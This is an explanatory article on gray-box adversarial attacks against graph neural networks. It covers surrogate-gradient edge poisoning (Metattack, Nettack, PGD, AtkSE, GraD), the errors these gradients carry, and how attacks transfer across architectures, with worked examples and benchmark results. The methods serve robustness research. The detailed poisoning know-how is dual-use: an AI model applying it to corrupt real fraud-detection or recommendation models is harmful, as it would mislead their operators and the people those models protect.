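# Attacking and testing gray-box graph neural networks without the victim's gradients

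## What is a gray-box attack on a graph neural network, and when are gradients unavailable?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine learning model whose input is a graph, which is a set of nodes with edges connecting some pairs of them. The nodes may be people and the edges friendships, or they may be papers and citations. People use GNNs for recommendation, drug discovery and fraud detection, where the links carry information that the separate items lack. A lender's model, for instance, may rate a customer partly by the credit of the people that customer deals with, which a dishonest customer can exploit. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes fraudsters who fake connections with several high-credit customers to get past a detection model.

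An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to a model's input or training data that makes the model give wrong answers. On a graph, the change is usually a few added or deleted edges, or a few new nodes. An attacker who can see the whole model can compute the gradient of its error with respect to every edge to estimate which change would do the most harm. A gray-box attacker has only partial knowledge, typically the graph and the training labels, and cannot compute the victim model's gradients because its trained parameters are hidden. The same methods are useful to the model's builders. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018), one of the first papers on the subject, also presents its attacks as a way to diagnose trained classifiers.

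### One round of message passing

Two matrices describe a graph with $N$ nodes. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a 1 in row $i$, column $j$ if nodes $i$ and $j$ share an edge, and a 0 otherwise. The feature matrix $X$ has one row of numbers per node. Cora, a citation network used throughout this literature, has 2,708 papers, 5,429 citation links and 1,433 features per paper, which record the words in that paper.

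In node classification, the model is given one graph with labels on a few nodes and predicts the labels of the others. On Cora, it sorts papers into seven subjects, usually from 20 labelled papers per subject. Training also uses the unlabelled papers and their links, but not their labels. In graph classification, each whole graph has a label; for example, the graph may be a molecule and the label its function.

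GNNs do both jobs by message passing: each node repeatedly collects information from its neighbours and updates its own. The most common version is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016) introduced in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. One layer computes

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right).$$

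Here $H^{(l)}$ holds the nodes' vectors at layer $l$, starting from $H^{(0)} = X$. $\tilde{A}$ is the adjacency matrix with a link added from every node to itself, and $\tilde{D}$ is a diagonal matrix that counts each node's links, including the one to itself. $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. The two factors of $\tilde{D}^{-1/2}$ multiply what node $j$ sends to node $i$ by $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, where $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the two nodes' link counts. A node with many links therefore has less influence through each link than a node with few.

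A four-node example shows this. The nodes form a row, 1–2–3–4, and have single features of 1, 1, −1 and −3. To keep the arithmetic simple, we set the learned weight to 1, omit $\sigma$, and use the sign of the result as the class. Nodes 1 and 4 have link counts of 2, and nodes 2 and 3 have link counts of 3. Node 1's result is half of its own feature plus $1/\sqrt{6}$ (about 0.41) of node 2's, which totals about 0.91. If an attacker adds an edge between nodes 1 and 4, the row becomes a ring, every link count becomes 3, and each node's result is the average of its own feature and its two neighbours' features.

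| Node | Feature | After one round | After one round, with edge 1–4 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.91 | −0.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| 3 | −1 | −1.22 | −1.00 |
| 4 | −3 | −1.91 | −1.00 |

Only node 1 has changed class. The new edge caused this by bringing in node 4's −3 and by cutting the weight of node 1's own feature from a half to a third.

The attacker can change node 1's value without touching node 1. GCNs usually have two layers, so information travels two steps. In the original row, node 1 has a value of 0.62 after two rounds. If the attacker links nodes 2 and 4, node 1 keeps the same neighbour, but its value after two rounds drops to 0.23 because node 2 now passes on information from node 4. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, trace this weakness to graph convolution's use of the neighbourhood, which is also what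 makes it work.

### Other ways of combining neighbours

*Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) showed that at least eight earlier models fit one template, with a message function, an update function and, for whole-graph predictions, a readout function that pools all the nodes into one vector. Architectures differ mainly in how they fill in the template. Besides the GCN, five recur as victims of attack:

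- In GraphSAGE, which Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017) introduced in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, each node draws a fixed-size random sample of neighbours, aggregates their vectors (by mean or maximum, for example) and joins the result to its own vector.
- The graph attention network (GAT) of Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), from *Graph Attention Networks*, learns how much weight each neighbour deserves, with the weights around a node summing to one.
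- Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, proposed the graph isomorphism network (GIN), which adds the neighbours' vectors up instead of averaging them and feeds the total, with the node's own vector, through a small neural network.
- APPNP, from *Predict then Propagate* by Klicpera, Bojchevski and Günnemann (2018), first makes a prediction from each node's own features and then spreads the predictions along the edges for many steps, mixing a fixed share of the original prediction back in each time.
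- Principal neighbourhood aggregation (PNA) takes the mean, standard deviation, maximum and minimum of the neighbours all at once; Corso, Cavalleri and colleagues (2020), in *Principal Neighbourhood Aggregation for Graph Nets*, keep three versions of each, one plain and two that grow or shrink with the number of neighbours.

These choices change the effect of an added edge. In the earlier example, again without the learned parts, adding the edge between nodes 1 and 4 lowers a GIN-style sum over node 1 and its neighbours from 2 to −1. It lowers the mean of the neighbours alone, used in one form of GraphSAGE, from 1 to −1. The maximum of the neighbours stays at 1, because node 4's value is only −3. So an edge that flips a GCN's output can leave the output of a layer that takes maxima unchanged. Trained models are less clear-cut because they transform the vectors before pooling them, but the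 example shows why it matters whether the attacker knows the architecture.

### What the attacker is trying to do

The victim is the model under attack. An evasion attack changes the graph after the victim has been trained, while a poisoning attack changes it beforehand so that the victim learns from corrupted data. A targeted attack aims at particular nodes, and an untargeted one aims to lower accuracy across the test nodes. Some attackers rewire existing nodes or alter their features. Others use node injection, adding new nodes with features and links they choose and leaving the existing edges alone, much as a spammer opens new accounts.

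Jin and colleagues write nearly all of this as one optimisation problem. With slightly simplified notation, the attacker looks for a changed graph $G' = (A', X')$ that solves

$$\min_{G'} \sum_{u \in V_t} \ell_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(G')_u,\, y_u\big)$$

subject to

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(G_{\text{train}})\big), \qquad \|A' - A\|_0 + \|X' - X\|_0 \le \Delta.$$

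$V_t$ is the set of nodes under attack, $y_u$ is the class of node $u$, and $f_{\theta^*}$ is the victim with its trained parameters $\theta^*$. The attack loss $\ell_{\text{atk}}$ is often the ordinary classification loss with its sign reversed, so minimizing it makes the victim misclassify nodes. For evasion, $G_{\text{train}}$ is the clean graph and $\theta^*$ stays fixed. For poisoning, $G_{\text{train}}$ is the changed graph $G'$, which makes the problem much harder because every edit the attacker considers would produce a differently trained victim.

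The last condition is the budget, which limits how many edges the attacker can change. The symbol $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts the entries that differ, and since an undirected edge appears twice in the adjacency matrix, papers that allow $\Delta$ edge changes often write the limit as $2\Delta$. For untargeted attacks, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?*, give the usual limit as 5% of the edges, or about 271 edges on Cora. Targeted attacks can work with far fewer. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, allowed a single edge change per target in one set of evasion tests. With that budget, six published attacks made a GCN misclassify between 26% and 32% of the targeted Cora papers, all of which it had classified correctly before the attack. A crude baseline that picks edges based on the nodes'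 degrees and features caused 13% to be misclassified.

To make the changes less noticeable, Zügner and Günnemann also require that no node lose its last edge and that the overall distribution of link counts shift only marginally. Even within such limits, there are too many possible changes to try them all. Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of nodes that the attacker could link or unlink, which gives almost seven trillion ways to choose two changes. Gradients are attractive because the structural gradient, the derivative of the attacker's loss with respect to each entry of $A$, scores every pair at once.

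### White, gray and black boxes

Computing that gradient for the victim requires the victim's parameters. An attacker without them can train a surrogate, a stand-in model, and hope for transfer, meaning that changes chosen on the surrogate also harm the victim. How good a surrogate the attacker can build depends on what else the attacker knows. Jin and colleagues distinguish three levels of access:

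| Setting | Trained parameters | Training labels | Graph and features | Victim's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gray-box | No | Usually | Usually | Usually not used |
| Black-box | No | No | Yes | By query |

Published usage is much less consistent than the table. In *Surrogate as Teacher*, Peng and Xu (2026) take gray-box to mean that the attacker typically knows the victim's architecture and training data and lacks only the trained parameters. Liu and colleagues define it by access to the training labels. Ngo and colleagues also define it by training data and labels, but they keep each attack's surrogate the same for every victim, reasoning that a real attacker may not know the architecture. The term therefore covers attackers who can train a close copy of the victim as well as those whose surrogate may be quite different from it.

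Papers disagree on which attacks count as gray-box. In Metattack, the poisoning method of Zügner and Günnemann, the attacker does not know the victim's architecture and has no access to its parameters or outputs. Jin and colleagues classify it as gray-box because it uses the training labels. *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (2020) describes much the same routine, training a surrogate locally and transferring the altered graph, as a practical black-box attack. *Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) applies "black-box" to a method that relies on gradients and makes no queries.

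In yet another usage, Dai and colleagues call an attack "practical black-box" when the attacker can submit graphs to the victim and see its predictions, either with confidence scores or as labels alone. In their "restrict black-box" setting, the attacker can query the victim about some examples but must attack different ones. They rank the settings from most to least information available to the attacker: white-box, practical black-box with scores, practical black-box with labels only, and restrict black-box.

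A reinforcement learning attacker learns by trial and error. Researchers call most of these attacks black-box because the attacker queries the victim to find out how well each trial went. In *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026), for example, the reward is the change in the victim's loss after each step. The loss is measured against the victim's initial prediction, so the attacker needs no true labels. *Black-box Node Injection Attack for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) also uses "black-box" for an attacker with "little knowledge of target model and training data". However, Jin and colleagues list NIPA, a reinforcement learning attack that injects nodes, as gray-box.

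Neither a gray-box nor a black-box attacker necessarily knows strictly more than the other, so a black-box attack is therefore not just a harder gray-box attack. A gray-box attacker may have every training label but no outputs from the victim, while a black-box attacker may have no labels but query the victim thousands of times. Comparing their success rates means little without knowing how many queries each made. *A Survey of Adversarial Learning on Graphs* (2020) is more careful, grading knowledge of the data (perfect, moderate or minimal) separately from knowledge of the model. It also records the term "no-box" for attacks developed on a surrogate.

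### Three reasons for having no gradient

Whatever the label, an attacker can lack the victim's gradient for three quite different reasons, and they call for different remedies.

Hidden parameters are the easiest obstacle to work around. An attacker who knows the victim's architecture and has its training data can train a surrogate that combines information from neighbouring nodes by the same rule. The surrogate's weights will differ from the victim's because training starts from random numbers, but its gradient is still an estimate of the victim's gradient. Peng and Xu describe this situation.

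An unknown architecture is worse because, although the attacker can still train and differentiate a surrogate, the result may be the gradient of the wrong function. In the four-node example, an attacker using a GCN surrogate would choose the edge between nodes 1 and 4, but that edge would not affect a victim that took maxima. Researchers test for this by choosing the changes on one architecture and measuring the harm on several. For instance, the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues has GCN, GraphSAGE, GIN and PNA among its victims.

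Such a collection of victims has heterogeneous architectures, which are different from heterogeneous graphs. A heterogeneous graph has several types of node and edge, such as authors, papers and venues with different relations between them. *Blackknife* (2026) attacks models built for these graphs. It works in what it calls a "strict black-box setting", with no access to the victim's gradients or scores, and uses a local surrogate for guidance. An attack can involve either kind of heterogeneity without the other. For example, a GCN and a GIN trained on Cora are heterogeneous architectures on a graph with one type of node.

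The remaining obstacle is a step between the attacker's edit and the final result that has no derivative. Even an attacker with a perfect copy of the victim can lack gradients because of such a step. Discrete edges alone do not create this obstacle. An edge is either present or absent, so strictly speaking the loss has no derivative with respect to it, but Zügner and Günnemann treat the entries of $A$ as real numbers while they differentiate and then flip whole edges. Dai and colleagues do much the same in their white-box attack, with an adjustable coefficient on every pair of nodes, linked or not.

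This method stops working when the model is only one part of a longer pipeline. For example, if the attacker edits source code that a separate program converts into a graph, a gradient on the graph can identify an edge to add, but not which line of code to change. There may be no line the attacker could change to add only that edge.

Rules about which edits count can have the same effect. Dai and colleagues include such a rule in their definition of an attack, as an "equivalency indicator" that equals 1 if the changed graph still means the same thing and 0 if it does not. In one version, the attacker may change only a few edges and may join only nodes that were already close together. This rule is easy to combine with a gradient, since the attacker can exclude the forbidden pairs of nodes. In the other version, a gold-standard classifier checks whether the edit preserved the true class. It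 returns only a yes or no for each finished graph, without indicating which changes would turn a no into a yes. A requirement that an edited circuit still compute the same function belongs to this second type.

A better surrogate removes much of the difficulty caused by hidden parameters and may help with an unknown architecture, but it doesn't help when a step has no derivative. Trial-and-error search can in principle handle all three obstacles because it needs only a score for each candidate. If that score comes from a surrogate, though, the search will inherit the surrogate's errors about the victim, even if it never computes a gradient.

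## How do a surrogate's gradients choose edges, and where do they go wrong?

Most gray-box attacks that poison a graph's edges build on Metattack. The attacker trains a surrogate, differentiates through the training to estimate how changing each possible edge would affect the trained model, changes the edge predicted to harm the model most, and trains again. The predictions are accurate enough to do real damage, but they contain errors that would remain even if the surrogate had the same architecture as the victim.

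### Metattack, one edge at a time

Metattack tackles the poisoning problem from the previous section with a specific attack loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{self}}$:

$$\max_{A'} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{self}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(A')\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta}(A')\big).$$

The outer level chooses the graph, and the inner level trains the surrogate on it. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}$ is the cross-entropy on the labelled nodes, which for each node is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct class. The attacker wants to raise the same loss on the unlabelled nodes but lacks their labels, so Zügner and Günnemann first train a surrogate on the clean graph and use its predictions as pseudo-labels. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{self}}$ is the cross-entropy on the unlabelled nodes against these pseudo-labels. They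 call the version that raises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{self}}$ Meta-Self and the version that raises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}$ Meta-Train.

The surrogate is a two-layer GCN without the nonlinear step between its layers, $\text{softmax}(\hat{A}^2 X W)$. Here $\hat{A}$ is the normalised adjacency matrix, and softmax turns each node's raw class scores into probabilities. Each round of the attack then goes as follows:

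1. Give the surrogate new random weights and train it for 100 steps on the current graph.
2. Compute the meta-gradient, the derivative of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{self}}$ after training with respect to every entry of the adjacency matrix.
3. Multiply each entry by $1 - 2a_{uv}$, which is 1 for an absent edge and −1 for a present one. The result scores each pair by the predicted rise in loss if the attacker flips it, adding a missing edge or deleting an existing one.
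4. Flip the pair with the highest score that the constraints allow.

The rounds continue until the budget runs out.

The second step is what distinguishes Metattack from a plain gradient attack. If $\theta_T$ stands for the weights after $T$ training steps, the meta-gradient has two parts:

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\text{self}}}{dA} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{self}}}{\partial A} + \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{self}}}{\partial \theta_T}\,\frac{d\theta_T}{dA}, \qquad \frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{dA} = \frac{d\theta_t}{dA} - \alpha\,\frac{d}{dA}\nabla_{\theta}\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta_t}(A)\big).$$

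The direct part of the gradient treats the weights as fixed. The other part accounts for the edge's effect on the weights at every training step, with learning rate $\alpha$, back to their random initialization.

The two parts can have opposite signs. For example, a model might have one weight $w$ and one possible edge of strength $a$. Its training loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-a)^2$, which pulls $w$ towards $a$, and the attacker wants to raise a loss of $2w - a$. Two training steps from $w = 0$ with a learning rate of 0.5 give $w = 0.75a$. With the weight held fixed, strengthening the edge seems to lower the attacker's loss at a rate of 1. With training included, the loss is $1.5a - a = 0.5a$, so strengthening the edge raises it.

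Zügner and Günnemann tested how much this matters on Cora-ML, a real citation network similar to Cora, by changing 5% of its edges and training GCNs on the result. Meta-Self raised the error rate from 16.6% to 24.5%, while a version that ignored the training part reached only 17.2%. DICE, a baseline that links random pairs from different classes and cuts random links within classes, reached 18.0% even though it had every true label. About 71% of Meta-Self's changes also linked nodes from different classes, so its advantage must come largely from which pairs it links. A variant with all the true labels reached 21.0%, less than Meta-Self with guessed labels, so missing labels don't limit Meta-Self.

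The altered edges do most of their harm by changing the weights the model learns in training. In another test, Zügner and Günnemann altered a quarter of the edges. A model trained on the clean graph still classified about 83% of nodes correctly on the altered graph, while a model trained on the altered graph classified only about half correctly, even on the clean graph.

Differentiating through the training also biases the attack towards edges that touch a labelled node, as Yoon, In and colleagues (2024) showed in *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective*. On Citeseer, another citation network, Metattack made about 182 edits per run, and on average fewer than one of them joined two unlabelled nodes, although such pairs make up about 81% of all pairs when a tenth of the nodes are labelled. The surrogate trains only on labelled nodes, so an edge far from all of them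 hardly affects its weights and gets a small score. When Yoon and colleagues removed the part of the gradient that passes through training, the edits spread out but the attack became weaker. Adding a loss on the unlabelled nodes to the surrogate's training worked better, but the gain was modest. A GCN's accuracy on Cora fell to 75.3%, compared with 76.9% under Metattack.

### How Nettack, FGA, PGD and PR-BCD differ

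Nettack, which Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann introduced in 2018, attacks one node at a time and can change features as well as edges. It uses nearly the same linear surrogate but trains it once, on the clean graph, and keeps the weights fixed while scoring candidate edits. FGA, the fast gradient attack of Chen and colleagues (2018), also attacks one node using a trained model with fixed weights. It differentiates that node's loss with respect to the adjacency matrix, flips the pair with the largest gradient, and repeats. Neither method accounts for the retraining that follows a poisoning attack. Zügner and Günnemann turned Nettack into an attack on a whole network by giving it random targets one after another. With changes limited to 5% of the number of edges in Citeseer, this version raised a GCN's error rate from 28.5% to 31.9%, while Meta-Self raised it to 34.6%.

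PGD, or projected gradient descent, adjusts all the pairs at once instead of choosing one. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, give every pair a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly to flip it. Each round moves these numbers along the gradient, then brings them back within the budget by subtracting the same amount from each and cutting off anything below 0 or above 1. With a budget of one edge, for example, strengths of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 become 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The attacker then uses the final numbers as probabilities to draw several random sets of whole flips, and keeps the most harmful set that fits the budget. Xu and colleagues have one version that keeps the model's weights fixed and another that updates them during the attack.

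The fixed-weight version is a poor choice for poisoning. When Yoon and colleagues attacked Cora using PGD with a cross-entropy loss, a retrained GCN still reached 83.7% accuracy, compared with 83.6% on the clean graph.

Both Metattack and PGD store a number for every pair of nodes, so their memory use grows with the square of the graph's size. PubMed, a citation network with 19,717 nodes, requires around 20 GB of memory. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) avoids this with PR-BCD (projected randomized block coordinate descent), which runs PGD on a random block of pairs, keeps the pairs that have gained weight and replaces the others with new random ones. Memory use then depends on the block's size, and the researchers could attack a graph of about 2.4 million nodes as a whole. The paper assumes white-box access, but a gray-box attacker can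 run the same procedure on a surrogate.

### The jump from 0 to 1

All these gradients measure how the loss changes when an edge's strength changes slightly, but the attacker has to add or delete the whole edge. With the weights fixed, adding an edge changes the loss by $\int_0^1 g(a)\,da$, where $g(a)$ is the gradient of the loss when the edge has strength $a$. The gradient attacks use only $g(0)$ to estimate this change.

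Suppose that edge A has gradient $0.8 - 2a$ at strength $a$, and edge B has a constant gradient of 0.3. At $a = 0$, edge A looks far better to the attacker because its gradient is 0.8. But adding A completely changes the loss by $0.8 - 1 = -0.2$, which helps the victim, while adding B raises the loss by 0.3. Edge A does the most harm at a strength of 0.4, where it raises the loss by only 0.16, and no real edge can have that strength.

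The same thing happens in an actual GCN layer. In the four-node row from the previous section, let the new edge between nodes 1 and 4 have strength $a$. Node 1's value is then

$$h_1(a) = \frac{1}{2+a} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3(2+a)}} - \frac{3a}{2+a}.$$

It falls from 0.91 to −0.33, a change of −1.24, but its slope at $a = 0$ is −1.85. The gradient overstates the effect by about half because the link counts in the denominators grow as the edge gets stronger. This error would not mislead an attacker considering only this edge, but it could mislead one ranking thousands of pairs, where nodes have different link counts.

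Liu and colleagues built AtkSE to reduce such errors. It replaces the starting gradient with the mean of the gradients at strengths of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 during the flip. For edge A the mean is −0.4, which differs from the true value of −0.2 but correctly ranks A below B. For the edge in the four-node row the mean is −1.14, which is much closer to the true value than the starting gradient is.

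This correction has two limits. AtkSE keeps the surrogate's weights fixed while it varies the edge, though a poisoned victim would train on the finished graph. Averaging also takes too long to apply to every pair, so AtkSE applies it only to the 64 pairs with the largest ordinary gradients. It therefore misses pairs that have a small gradient at the start but a large total effect.

### Interacting edges, random starts and noisy features

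An edge's effect also depends on which other edges the attacker adds. In the four-node row, linking nodes 1 and 3 lowers node 1's value by 0.53. If the attacker has already linked nodes 1 and 4, the same edge lowers it by only 0.24, because node 1's weight is now split among more links. Together the two edges lower the value by 1.49, while their separate effects add up to 1.77.

Metattack handles part of this problem by recomputing all the scores after each flip. It still picks one edge at a time, so it can miss two edits that have a large effect only when combined. PGD can strengthen such edges jointly, but it uses fractional edges and has to round them at the end. Geisler and colleagues recommend monitoring the rounding error.

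AtkSE saves time by varying 16 candidate edges at once, which reintroduces some interaction error. Liu and colleagues argue that so few pairs, out of millions, will rarely share a node. But these are the highest-scoring pairs, and since Metattack's edits cluster around the labelled nodes, they probably share nodes more often than random pairs would.

A surrogate's random initial weights cause a different kind of error, since two surrogates trained on the same graph from different weights give different gradients. Liu and colleagues retrained a surrogate 500 times and recorded the gradients of two edges. The first edge's gradient averaged about 0.007 and the second's about 0.004, and attacking the first did more harm. But the two ranges overlapped, so an attacker who trained only once could easily have picked the wrong edge. Metattack trains its surrogate once per round, with new random initial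 weights each time.

One remedy is to train several surrogates and average their gradients, but this multiplies the computation. AtkSE instead adds 0.8 times the previous round's accumulated gradient to the new gradient. Counting back from the newest round, the weights are 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on. Their sum approaches 5 over many rounds, so the newest gradient ends up with only about a fifth of the total weight. The older gradients were computed on slightly different graphs, but they should still be useful because each round changes only one edge.

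Node features also add noise to the gradients. An edge carries information between nodes, so its gradient depends on the features of the nodes around it. On Citeseer, Liu and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to the features near one edge, and the edge's gradient fluctuated visibly. Citeseer's features are zeros and ones, so a shift that small is meaningless for the classification. AtkSE computes the gradient on five slightly noisy copies of the features and averages the results. This averaging was the least useful of AtkSE's three corrections in the tests below, and a plot of one edge doesn't show how often such noise changes which edge ranks first.

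### When the loss rises and accuracy does not fall

The remaining error would remain even if the attacker could predict the loss perfectly. The attacker wants to lower accuracy, but accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so the attack uses cross-entropy instead. Geisler and colleagues found that this substitution can fail badly when the budget is small. In some attacks on 1% of the edges, accuracy fell at first and then recovered almost to its clean level while cross-entropy kept rising. The mismatch was clearest in single-layer GCNs on directed graphs. It was weaker in ordinary two-layer and three-layer GCNs, and mattered less with large budgets.

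The cause is the way cross-entropy weights the nodes. Let $q$ be the probability that the model gives a node's labelled class. The node's loss is $-\log q$, and by the chain rule

$$\frac{\partial(-\log q)}{\partial A} = -\frac{1}{q}\,\frac{\partial q}{\partial A}.$$

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias*, blame the factor $1/q$. It equals 10 for a node with $q = 0.1$ and 2.5 for one with $q = 0.4$, so an edge's total gradient comes disproportionately from nodes the model already misclassifies.

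The factor alone exaggerates the imbalance, because $\partial q/\partial A$ also shrinks as $q$ approaches zero. A fairer comparison uses the raw class scores that go into the softmax. In the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to those scores, each wrong class contributes its own probability and the labelled class contributes $q - 1$. The absolute values add up to $2(1-q)$, as Peng and Xu also derive. The ratio between the two example nodes is then 1.8 to 1.2 instead of 4 to 1, but a node still gets the most weight when the model already misclassifies it with high confidence.

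The researchers who built AtkSE also proposed a remedy called GraD, for "gradient debias". It keeps Metattack's surrogate, retraining and greedy flips, and changes only the attacker's loss. The attacker now lowers $q$, summed over the unlabelled nodes, instead of raising $-\log q$. This removes the factor $1/q$, so the weight on a node becomes $2q(1-q)$.

| Probability $q$ of the labelled class | Weight with cross-entropy | Weight with GraD's loss |
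|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 1.60 | 0.32 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a two-class task. An attacker deletes an edge, which leaves one node with $q = 0.2$ and its former neighbour with $q = 0.6$. The first is now misclassified, so the next edit should target the second. Cross-entropy gives the first node twice as much weight, 1.6 against 0.8, so the attacker is likely to keep targeting it. GraD's loss gives the second node more weight, 0.48 against 0.32. The weights influence the choice of edge but do not determine it, because the edge scores also depend on how much each edge can change a node's class scores.

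Poisoned graphs show this pattern. After a Meta-Self attack, a GCN has very low confidence in the original class of many nodes and very high confidence in the original class of many others, which the attacker never reached. GraD leaves fewer nodes at both extremes. In the original tests, changing 5% of the edges with GraD cut a GCN's accuracy to 71.4% on Cora and 55.8% on Citeseer, compared with 75.8% and 60.4% for Meta-Self.

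GraD's loss still doesn't measure accuracy directly. A drop in $q$ from 0.9 to 0.6 counts as much as one from 0.6 to 0.3, but with two classes only the second changes the model's prediction. Geisler and colleagues argue that a good loss should give no reward for attacking nodes that are already misclassified and should favour correctly classified nodes close to the decision boundary. The simplest such loss is cross-entropy restricted to the correctly classified nodes. In a greedy attack on PubMed that flipped one edge at a time, this loss doubled the drop in accuracy.

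With PGD, however, the restricted loss hardly helped. Once a node is misclassified, its gradient becomes zero and the edges responsible stop gaining strength. The budget step still subtracts from every edge, so those edges weaken until the model classifies the node correctly again, and the node keeps alternating between correct and incorrect. Geisler and colleagues solved this by using the hyperbolic tangent of the margin, which is the highest wrong-class score minus the correct class's score. This loss is steepest at the decision boundary and flattens out on both sides, but it still gives a small gradient after the node is misclassified. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) used it for all of its robustness tests.

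The best loss depends on how the attacker searches. A loss that works well with greedy edge flips can fail with PGD, even when the model, graph and budget are the same.

### What AtkSE gained, and whether the gains held up

In 2022, AtkSE combined the averaged flip, the accumulated gradients and the noisy copies in one attack. It kept the cross-entropy loss, so it addressed none of the problems that GraD did. Liu and colleagues poisoned 5% of the edges in four networks and trained victims from scratch. The table gives the victims' accuracy on three of those networks. Polblogs is a network of political blogs with two classes.

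| Network and victim | Clean | Meta-Self | AtkSE | AtkSE's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 81.7% | 75.8% | 73.7% | 2.1 |
| Cora, GraphSAGE | 80.8% | 74.9% | 73.3% | 1.6 |
| Citeseer, GCN | 69.9% | 60.4% | 59.5% | 0.9 |
| Citeseer, GraphSAGE | 69.8% | 60.8% | 60.7% | 0.1 |
| Polblogs, GCN | 95.4% | 75.8% | 71.5% | 4.3 |
| Polblogs, GraphSAGE | 90.5% | 64.1% | 65.6% | −1.5 |

On the fourth network, Cora-ML, AtkSE gained 2.2 points against the GCN and 0.9 against GraphSAGE. Overall, it gained in seven of the eight comparisons, three times by less than one point, and lost in one.

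Liu and colleagues also removed each correction in turn. The full attack reduced a GCN's accuracy on Cora to 73.7%. Accuracy was 75.2% without the accumulated gradients, 74.6% without the averaged flip and 74.5% without the noisy copies. Across all the networks and victims, only five of 24 removals raised accuracy by a full point or more, and two lowered it slightly. Results typically varied by 0.3 to 1 point between repeated runs, so the tests are stronger evidence that the accumulated gradients help on Cora than that any correction helps in general.

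Two later papers reran AtkSE and GraD alongside Meta-Self, using the original code and published settings. The next table shows how many more points each attack took off a GCN's accuracy than Meta-Self did in the same tests, again with 5% of the edges. Negative numbers mean that Meta-Self lowered accuracy more.

| Attack | Tested by | Cora | Cora-ML | Citeseer | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
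| AtkSE | Liu and colleagues | 2.1 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 4.3 |
| AtkSE | Yoon and colleagues | −2.6 | −4.2 | −6.1 | −2.1 |
| AtkSE | Peng and Xu | −1.9 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| GraD | Liu and colleagues | 4.4 | 1.2 | 4.6 | 6.3 |
| GraD | Yoon and colleagues | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| GraD | Peng and Xu | 5.7 | 0.7 | 7.9 | 3.2 |

AtkSE beat Meta-Self in seven of the twelve comparisons. GraD beat Meta-Self in eleven, although four of those wins were by less than 1.3 points. The set-ups differed. For example, Yoon and colleagues used only the largest connected part of each network, which leaves 2,485 of Cora's 2,708 papers. AtkSE may be more sensitive to such changes because its noise level has to be tuned for each network, while GraD adds no settings. Peng and Xu's own attack, MetaDist, also changes the loss to concentrate on nodes whose classification is uncertain, and it did more harm than AtkSE or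 GraD in all four of their GCN tests.

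## How much of an attack survives when the victim has a different architecture?

Most of the results so far come from attacking a GCN through a GCN surrogate. When the victim is a different kind of GNN, the attack can remain nearly as effective or lose almost all its effect. Peng and Xu saw both outcomes with one method, AtkSE. On Cora-ML, it reduced a GCN's accuracy by 10.2 points and a GAT's by 8.7. On Citeseer, it reduced the GCN's accuracy by 7.0 points and the GAT's by only 0.7. These results show that the attack's effect depends on both the victim's architecture and some property of the graph.

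### Which part of the gradient belongs to the architecture

Let $z_{i,c}$ be the model's raw score for class $c$ at node $i$. By the chain rule, and with the weights held fixed, the structural gradient of the attack loss is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}}{\partial A_{uv}} = \sum_i \sum_c \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}}{\partial z_{i,c}} \cdot \frac{\partial z_{i,c}}{\partial A_{uv}}.$$

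The loss part, $\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}/\partial z_{i,c}$, measures how much the attacker gains by moving a score. The architecture part, $\partial z_{i,c}/\partial A_{uv}$, measures how far the edge moves that score. Peng and Xu describe the architecture part as depending only on the GNN's design, which is a little too strong, since it also depends on the learned weights and the node features. Still, two GCNs trained on the same graph compute it by the same formula, while a GCN and a GAT use different ones.

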